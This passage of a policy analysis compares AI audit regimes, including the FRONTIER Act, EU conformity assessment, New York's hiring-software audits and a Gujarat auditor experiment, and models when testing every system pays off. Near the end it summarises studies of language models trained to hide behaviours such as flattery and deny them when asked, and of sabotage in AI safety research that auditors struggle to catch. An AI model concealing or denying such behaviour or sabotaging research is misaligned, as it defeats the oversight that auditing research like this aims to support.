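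The bill guards against this mainly by obliging the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and to review them every year. A compliance audit will show a good deal about safety if those requirements are demanding, but little more than whether the company follows its own framework if they only list topics the framework must mention.

Compliance audits still have a practical advantage, because an auditor can check from records whether a company ran a test on time, even if experts disagree about how good the test is. An adequacy assessment depends much more on judgement. According to the law firm Cooley, one of the main differences between AI audits and the audits companies already know is that AI auditors must evaluate complex judgements about model safety and catastrophic risk.

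The FRONTIER Act's standard shows how hard that judgement could be. Risk reduction is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. No one can currently tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 3% chance with much confidence, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions.

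The same standard allows more useful models to be more dangerous. If the benefits were worth $200 billion, the model in this example could have a 19% chance of causing the disaster and still pass. Congress may not want this. A limit on the probability of catastrophe that applied regardless of the benefits would prevent it, though an IVO would still have to estimate that probability.

A bad assessment also has limited consequences. If Larkfield received one on 1 June, it would have until 15 June to tell the IVO what it planned to do, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether that was enough. By 1 July, Larkfield would have to send the Under Secretary a report that included the IVO's opinion. Larkfield could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it missed these steps or misled anyone in its report, but this part of the bill does not list inadequate safeguards as a punishable violation.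 Larkfield could keep selling the model during the disagreement unless the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, which could lead to an emergency order.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

The European Union defines its largest class by how systems are used. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment before a company sells it. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's rules on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The company must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

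The company usually carries out this assessment itself, without having to involve an outside auditor. Under Article 43, developers of systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and most of the other listed uses follow a procedure called internal control. They check their own quality management and technical documents against the Act, then sign a declaration that the system complies.

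Biometric systems, including those that recognise faces, are the main exception among the listed uses. Their developers can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved. AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, follows the procedures in those laws, many of which involve an outside body.

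The EU therefore has a trigger that covers a whole class of systems, but it does not generally require third-party audits. A hiring company's customers would know that the company had signed a declaration and that a regulator could punish it if the declaration was false, but not whether anyone outside the company had tested the system.

A company can also decide that its system isn't high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The company must document its reasons. This exception keeps trivial programs out of the class, but the company making the first decision would save money by keeping its system out.

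These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards were late.

Other countries have asked for more outside scrutiny. Cooley reports that Vietnam's AI law requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before companies deploy them and again after significant changes.

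### California's bills on auditors

California requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks but does not require audits. Two bills from 2025 focused on auditors instead.

SB 813, as introduced, would have the state Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary, but developers that obtained it would gain a defence if someone sued them for injuries or property damage caused by the system. A developer that thought this reward too small could decline to be audited. Certification would be most valuable to companies that expected lawsuits, which is a useful incentive. But if a certifier missed a fault, the victims could find it harder to win compensation.

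AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let the public report misconduct by auditors. It would not require any class of developers to hire them. A state could pass such a bill first and add compulsory audits later, once it knew which auditors were available.

### Review of every model before release

The routine audits in SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act follow a calendar, so a developer could release several models between one audit and the next. Some proposals would instead require a review of every frontier model before its release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for such reviews. Sexton's memo *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, also favours review before release.

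Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a government version in 2025. Their bill would make the Department of Energy responsible for approvals, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight based on the results of the bill's testing programme. The recommendation would have to cover risks such as models that replicate themselves or help to build weapons.

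A review before release happens while the developer can still change the model and nobody outside the company depends on it. The developer also wants permission to launch, so it has a strong reason to answer questions quickly. An auditor who finds a fault six months after release may have to persuade the company to withdraw a product with millions of users.

Critics object first to the delay a review would cause. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days, a 30-day review would take up more than a quarter of that interval. Queues could make the wait longer. Eight developers releasing three models a year each would need 24 reviews, which two teams could just about complete if each review took one team four weeks. But developers often launch close together, and if four submitted models in the same week, two would wait four weeks before their review began.

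Supporters could answer that much of the review can happen during the developer's own final tests, when the model would not be on sale anyway. The law could set a deadline after which the developer may launch if the reviewers have not objected. A deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but it would let dangerous models through if the agency had too few staff. Exempting minor updates would save time with less risk, as long as the developer did not alone decide which updates were minor.

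A fixed audit cost is easier for a large company to bear. A $5 million audit is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. The largest developers might also shape the tests to suit their own methods. Biometric Update quotes Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute warning that federal AI policy in general could follow the largest companies' agendas.

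Thresholds can remove most of the direct cost to small companies. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act defend its tiers on this ground, and Representative Scott Franklin told Ripon Advance that the act focuses on a handful of companies. A company must have spent $1 billion over three years to enter the large tier, so even an audit that cost $5 million a year would equal only 1.5% of that spending over the same period. Thresholds do less to limit large developers' influence over the standards, because a body that reviews only those developers will deal mainly with them. Lawmakers could reserve seats on the body for independent researchers and smaller firms, and limit the industry's share of its funding.

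A reviewer needs to know what to test and what result is good enough. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, raised this problem at a panel on 1 December 2026. Schruers wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before making audits compulsory, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The EU's experience supports him, since it set dates for its high-risk rules and then had to postpone them because the standards were not ready.

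The FRONTIER Act is designed to avoid fixing a standard too early. Each applicant to become an IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it would keep them current. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate before granting a licence, and would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. This would let auditors learn by doing the work, which a committee that waited for perfect standards could not do. However, developers could also choose the IVO with the least demanding plan. Acting early is riskier for a review that can block a release than for an audit that ends in recommendations, because a bad test in such a review would keep a good model off the market.

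A review at launch would miss harm from unreleased models, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. It could also add to the danger if it led developers to keep their most powerful models in-house for longer. Developers could use the stronger models for research and sell only weaker versions that pass easily.

A law could require the review before release, either at the end of training or before a company gives a model broad access to its own computers. Outsiders cannot see these events as easily as a release, so the developer would have to report them and an auditor would have to check that it had. For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act instead has an IVO examine the company continuously, including its internal use of models. SB 315 also makes large developers assess the risks of internal use, and Cooley notes that they must normally send the state a summary every three months.

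This last objection is the hardest to meet with a review that happens only at release. Lawmakers can reduce delay and cost by adjusting the details of the review, but a system used only inside the company would never reach it. Regular audits of the company would catch more of the danger from internal use, and a short review before release could then focus on what changes when the public gets access.

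### The FRONTIER Act after the 2026 elections

The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

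Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that later that month Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Developers do this work internally, so the change would extend audits to an area where triggering them at a model's release works least well.

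The revision would also protect state audit laws. The July bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the laws the clause targets. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that replaces the clause with "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that this approach would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one and override weaker ones. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

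The choice between the two clauses would determine whether some companies face any audit. Under the July bill, Marlow could lose its Illinois audit without getting a federal one. Under the November outline, Illinois could argue that its law protects people more because it covers Marlow. A developer in Larkfield's position could reply that the federal law is stronger because its audits also test whether safeguards are adequate. The final text would need to specify whether courts should compare the laws as a whole or requirement by requirement.

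If Congress passed the July bill on 1 July 2027, large developers would have a year to retain a federal auditor, six months longer than Illinois allows. The adequacy assessments would start later, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence. If the rules took the full 180 days, the deadline would fall at the end of December 2028 at the earliest. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. It asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, and to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

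The new majorities make hearings and votes more likely, but they don't guarantee a law. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. If President Trump vetoed the bill, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House to override him.

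A veto is plausible because the administration wants a single, light national standard and has opposed state rules of this kind. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that HB 286, which had the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and a similar revenue cutoff, was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the state's Republican-controlled Senate.

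None of the three speakers at the December panel was confident of a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some movement in Congress but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Doug Fiefia, who wrote HB 286, plans to reintroduce his legislation. He said Utah lawmakers were considering whether to make audits compulsory and how to handle conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

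## What compulsory audits have achieved so far

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, long enough for researchers and state officials to examine how the law works in practice. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to choose applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

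The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though applicants may be able to use the ratio as evidence in a lawsuit under another law.

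The city's rules leave the auditor a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The auditor can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list demographic coverage and data reliability among the law's weak points. Their company makes software for these audits.

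Employers that use the same vendor's software can also pool their data. Suppose a large employer considers 900 men and 900 women, and the software selects half of each group. A small employer considers 100 men and 100 women, and the same software selects 50 of the men and 20 of the women. The small employer's impact ratio for women is 0.4, but the pooled ratio is 0.94.

### Employers who decide that the law doesn't apply

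Local Law 144 covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interprets this narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer needs an audit if it relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

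Two employers can use identical software and have different duties. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and references 25%, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 35%, and doesn't need an audit as long as the score never overrules the other evidence. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

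In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers verified the results and asked employers about anything the students had missed. Out of 391 employers, they found audit reports from 18, notices to applicants from 13, and both from only 11. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cites a later crowd-sourced tracker that listed only 25 companies with published audits.

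The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered, sent their notices by email or put the report where the students didn't find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether employers without a visible report are violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its software for jobs in New York. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ in shops and warehouses.

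The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with low ratios in two areas, though it may have stopped using the software.

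So the public probably sees the better results, as with the voluntary disclosure described earlier, where the worst companies stay silent. But job applicants can infer even less from an employer's silence, because they don't know whether the employer uses any hiring software at all.

### The Comptroller's review

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city received two complaints in those two years.

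This was partly because some complaints never reached DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls didn't get through to the agency. The test consisted of only 12 calls, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

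DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. If all 17 were real, the city's review caught at most about 6% of the violations. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But all 32 companies had published audits, so neither review covered employers that had posted nothing.

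Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller found that DCWP did have this power but rarely used it. DCWP blamed a lack of resources.

Timko and Schmidt report that the city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office, whose experts it had seldom used. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

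DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The department could now use these resources to look for violations itself, which would reach employers that post nothing more effectively than a better helpline would.

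Connecticut drew on New York's law but chose not to copy its audits. From October 2027, a law its governor signed on 27 May 2026 will require employers to tell applicants about hiring software (Sheppard, *The Machine Learning Curve*, 2026), but it does not require bias audits (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

### Yearly audits of online platforms in Europe

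The European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Services Act requires each of them to have an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must respond to any recommendations within a month and publish the report within three months of receiving it.

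The platforms published their first reports in November 2024. The auditors reported both passes and failures, and in places gave no opinion, which the Act allows if they explain why. The overall opinions are a crude guide because a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with a badly designed complaint form could receive the same overall opinion as one that had neglected children's safety. To tell them apart, a reader has to compare the conclusions on each duty.

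An auditor can easily check whether a platform published a transparency report on time, but judging whether its measures against risks such as election manipulation are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the Act requires, is much harder. Daphne Keller of Stanford University warned in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that such rules push platforms towards procedures that auditors can count and standardise, whether or not these lead to better decisions about what people may post.

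The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, as Raji and colleagues noted of the Commission's original proposal. The final Act adds some protections. An auditor cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, or sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit.

The audits contributed little to the first fine under the Act. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but it had opened the investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. The audits may have led platforms to fix other faults quietly. Their overall effect is hard to measure because the law covers every platform of that size, leaving no similar unaudited group for comparison.

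### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, compares two ways of running a compulsory audit in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state already required many polluting factories to have their emissions audited, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. The state then changed these arrangements for some factories.

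The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. The researchers randomly put about half of them in a treatment group, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The treatment had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured the emissions again at randomly chosen factories.
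- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The audits therefore identified at most about 12% of the factories that were over the limit.

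Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the treatment factories. This suggests that the arrangements, rather than a shortage of honest auditors, had caused much of the false reporting.

Emissions from the treatment factories also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much emissions vary between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear a truthful report because the regulator concentrated its penalties on extreme violations.

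The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment cannot show how well each change would have worked alone. For instance, if auditors had been randomly assigned to factories without repeat measurements, they might still have been free to take bribes. An emissions reading also has a correct value that a second person can check with the same equipment, while much of an AI safety audit depends on judgement.

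### Credit-rating agencies and the proposed AI verifiers

The Gujarat results are directly relevant to a dispute over the FRONTIER Act, which would let the largest AI developers choose the IVO that assesses them. Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, criticizes the general model in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, comparing IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

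Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. An agency that refused its highest rating could lose the business to a more compliant competitor, so many risky packages ended up with the top grade. The agencies had government approval, as independent verification organizations (IVOs) would. But an agency would not suffer for bad ratings until years later, if at all, while a strict agency would lose customers immediately. Scholl expects IVOs to meet the government's minimum requirements and otherwise compete on speed and cost.

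He thinks the problem could be worse in AI. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire codes because it might burn down with them inside. An AI developer's customers would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so some might prefer a developer with a lenient IVO and more features.

The non-profit Fathom has promoted licensed verifiers for AI and welcomed the bill. It argues that competing IVOs would improve their methods faster than legislators could rewrite fixed rules, and that they would be accountable because they could lose their licences. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system, called "regulatory markets", in 2023. Scholl notes that the private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's system could also penalise developers, a power he finds missing from Fathom's proposal.

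Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, adds that each IVO would have a reputation to protect. He writes that no developer wants an IVO known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. But these are reasons to prefer a quick, cheap IVO, which is what Scholl fears. A reputation for finding serious faults would attract developers only if their customers, insurers or investors valued it.

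The threat to an IVO's licence is the stronger part of the case. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. It would therefore have a good reason to report faults in writing.

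How well this works depends on how soon anyone would discover a lenient assessment. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from a developer and has a 20% chance of losing that client if it is strict. Strictness then costs it an average of $4 million a year. If its licence is worth $100 million and leniency brings a 1% chance each year of a disaster that costs it the licence, leniency costs an average of only $1 million a year. But if officials repeat enough assessments to catch a lenient IVO one year in ten, and it loses its licence when caught, the cost of leniency rises to about $11 million a year and the IVO does better by being strict.

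The bill would also weaken another source of pressure on licensed IVOs by protecting them from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. People who lost property could not sue the IVO. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms would assess a model if a single disaster could bankrupt them, but this would leave the loss of its licence as the main penalty for a careless IVO.

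Scholl considers random assignment, which reformers discussed as a remedy for the rating agencies, but objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve testing. The second year in Gujarat suggests a way to avoid this problem. Factories did not choose their auditors, but auditors could earn more by being accurate, so they still had a reason to do better work. A public body could similarly assign more AI developers to the IVOs whose findings had held up when others repeated the tests. IVOs would still compete, but for the public body's approval rather than the developers'.

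### Which rules match what worked in Gujarat

Current laws and bills rely mostly on rules about conflicts of interest, and adopt few of the changes tested in Gujarat.

| Part of the Gujarat treatment | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, employer chooses | No, platform chooses | No, developer chooses | No, developer chooses |
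| Fixed fee from a central fund | No | No, but the fee cannot depend on the result | No, but the fee cannot depend on the result | No, but conflict-of-interest and funding rules would follow |
| Random repeat checks | No | No | No | Officials may order a repeat, but not at random |
| Reward for accuracy | No | No | No | No, but poor work can cost the licence |

The Illinois law, SB 315, also leaves developers to hire their own auditors. A ban on fees that depend on the result helps only to a limited extent, because an auditor paid a flat fee still wants the client to come back next year. A factory in Gujarat that could hire another auditor didn't need to offer a bonus for a clean report.

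The IVO scheme comes closest to Gujarat's because it allows for repeat assessments. The Under Secretary could order one to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, but would not have to, and the bill does not say that a different IVO must do the work. An IVO that knew it would be checking its own assessment would have little to fear from the repeat. Congress could require another IVO, chosen by the Under Secretary, to repeat a set share of assessments each year. IVOs would also have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not ask for changes to a finished report before officials saw it.

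A central fund would need a levy on developers. The bill would already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them, so Congress could raise those fees to cover assessments too and have the Under Secretary pay the IVOs. The bill would also require the Comptroller General to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry, and to recommend changes if they aren't. Those reports could reveal a lack of independence, but the first might arrive before any IVO had finished an assessment, and developers would by then have begun choosing their own IVOs.

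Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI than for factories. Only a few companies would be in the top tier, and there might be only three or four IVOs, some without the expertise to judge a particular risk. The Under Secretary could choose at random from the qualified IVOs and keep the same one for a few years, so that it had time to learn how the company works. Repeat checks would be most reliable for facts, such as whether a reported score can be reproduced. Officials should not treat every disagreement about whether safeguards are adequate as a sign of leniency.

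Honest reports also have to lead to action. The worst polluters in Gujarat cut their emissions because the regulator was willing to punish them. Fathom wants Congress to give the government more power to step in before a catastrophe is imminent and make AI developers fix the weaknesses that IVOs find.

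## Screening every system compared with testing the suspicious ones

Even honest, careful auditors make mistakes, and the effect depends partly on which systems they test. Suppose 1,000 companies each sell an AI system of the same kind, and 20 have a serious fault. The auditors' test flags 80% of faulty systems (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of sound ones (its specificity). Under a class-wide law, auditors test all 1,000. A regulator that acts only on suspicion has them test 100 systems that have drawn complaints or other warnings, including ten of the 20 faulty ones. The figures here and in the table are invented, and the table's results are averages, so they can include half a system.

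| Invented example | Test all 1,000 | Test 100 suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 16 | 8 |
| Faulty systems that pass the test | 4 | 2 |
| Faulty systems never tested | 0 | 10 |
| Faults left in use | 4 | 12 |
| Sound systems wrongly flagged | 49 | 4.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 64% |
| Faults found per 100 tests | 1.6 | 8 |

Testing only the suspected systems finds five times as many faulty systems per test but leaves three times as many in use. A better test would not help much, because auditors never examine ten of the 12 faulty systems left in use.

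If a regulator has already tested the 100 suspected systems, testing the other 900 would find eight more faults, about one for every 112 tests. It would also wrongly flag 44.5 sound systems, so only 15% of the new flags would be right.

### What a flag and a pass mean

The meaning of a result depends on how common the fault is in the group tested, as well as on the test. If *p* is the prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then:

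Chance that a flagged system is faulty = *p* × *Se* ÷ [*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)]

Chance that a passed system is faulty = *p* × (1 − *Se*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*) × *Sp*]

When auditors test all 1,000 systems, the first formula gives 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.049), or 25%, and the second gives 0.4%. The same test's flags would be right 7% of the time if only five of the 1,000 systems were faulty, and 64% of the time if 100 were. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which software for detecting AI-written essays catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its flags are right about 16% of the time if AI wrote one essay in 100, and 95% if AI wrote half of them.

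A pass is also less reassuring for a suspected system. In the invented example, 2.3% of the suspected systems that pass are faulty, compared with 1.1% of the untested systems that nobody suspected. A company may advertise that its system passed a for-cause audit, but that system is still about twice as likely to be faulty as one that was never suspected.

The regulator's results also depend on how well complaints and other warnings point to the faulty systems. The next table keeps the number of tests at 100 and varies how many of the tested systems are faulty.

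| Faulty systems among the 100 suspected (invented) | Faults found | Faults left in use | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no better than picking at random) | 1.6 | 18.4 | 25% |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 46% |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 64% |
| 20 (every faulty system) | 16 | 4 | 80% |

If every faulty system drew suspicion, testing the other 900 would produce only false alarms. Choosing systems at random would work just as well as testing the suspicious ones if suspicion were no better than chance at identifying faults.

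A sensitivity of 80% may be optimistic for hidden faults in AI models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 unwelcome behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in about 36% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. At a sensitivity of 58%, testing all 1,000 systems in the example would find about 12 of the 20 faults. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might do better. The experiment did not measure specificity, because every model had something to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026)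 measured false alarms and calculated that if 1% of research projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of their human auditors' flags would be right.

### When one more test is worthwhile

Whether to test another system depends on four things besides the accuracy of the test. Let *p* now be the chance that this particular system is faulty, *B* the damage prevented by finding and fixing the fault, *F* the cost of wrongly flagging a sound system, and *C* the cost of the test. A test that finds a fault prevents damage worth *B*, which happens with probability *p* × *Se*. The regulator should test the system if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

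*p* × *Se* × *B* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) × *F*

Solving for *p* gives the lowest chance of a fault that justifies a test:

*p* > [*C* + (1 − *Sp*) × *F*] ÷ [*Se* × *B* + (1 − *Sp*) × *F*]

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed this approach for doctors deciding whether to test a patient. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) give a version of the formula without *C*. They add that an expensive or harmful test may not be worthwhile for a patient whose risk is just above the threshold.

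Suppose a test costs $20,000, a false alarm costs $1 million because the company temporarily withdraws a sound product, and fixing a fault prevents $10 million in damage. The threshold is then 0.9%. Each unsuspected system has a 1.1% chance of being faulty, so the regulator should test every system. If fixing a fault prevents only $5 million in damage, the threshold rises to 1.7%, and the regulator should test only the suspected systems.

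In the second case, a regulator who looked only at the average could make the wrong choice. The average system has a 2% chance of being faulty, which is above the threshold, and testing all 1,000 would produce a net benefit of $11 million. But testing only the 100 suspected systems would produce $33.5 million, because testing the other 900 would lose $22.5 million. The decision to test another system should depend on that system's own chance of being faulty, given everything the regulator knows about it.

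False alarms account for most of the cost of testing the other 900 systems, at $44.5 million compared with $18 million for the tests themselves. Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would cut the cost of false alarms to $8.9 million and make it worthwhile to test every system, even if each fault did only $5 million in damage. A regulator that wants to justify a class-wide audit may therefore gain more from reducing false alarms than from making the test cheaper.

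The regulator should also act without testing when a fault is so likely that the test is not worth waiting for. With the same costs and $10 million in damage, this applies once the chance of a fault exceeds 32%. The case for suspending a model on preliminary evidence rests on this kind of calculation.

In medicine, the harm of a missed case can move these thresholds a long way. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study by Boyles and colleagues, who asked clinicians about hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. Their answers implied that testing a stable hospital patient was worthwhile if the chance of tuberculosis was above 8.2%. For an unstable patient, the threshold was 0.08%.

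Other studies in the same review found that doctors wanted much more certainty before treating a patient than the calculations required. The calculated thresholds for treating tuberculosis were around a 2–3% chance of disease, but most doctors would not treat until the chance reached 20–50%. One explanation is that they considered harm from an unnecessary treatment worse than the same harm from an untreated disease. Officials may hesitate to flag a company's product for similar reasons, particularly when the company can complain publicly about a false alarm but nobody knows about a missed fault.

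### Why one rule need not suit both frontier models and hiring tools

Under the formula, it can be worth testing every frontier model but only some hiring tools. Suppose auditing a frontier model costs $5 million, wrongly suspending it costs $1 billion, and a dangerous fault would do $50 billion of damage. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, an audit is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 0.14%, or about one in 700. Few people could be sure the chance was below that for a model nobody outside the company had examined. Auditing ten such models would cost $50 million, which is small compared with the possible damage.

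But with only ten models, the regulator could learn little from averages and could not estimate how common a rare fault is. If each model had a 2% chance of being faulty, there would be an 82% chance that none was. If all ten were sound, there would still be a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Auditors would do better to spend weeks on each model and investigate any flag further, rather than suspend a model because it failed one test.

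For hiring software, suppose that fixing a fault prevents $1 million in damage, a false alarm costs $200,000 and the test still costs $20,000. The threshold is then 3.7%, well above the average system's 2% chance of being faulty. This supports testing only suspicious systems, but rejected applicants seldom know enough to suspect a fault. Testing on suspicion could work better for medical tools, because clinicians can compare a tool's advice with what happens to the patient and may see clearer signs of harm.

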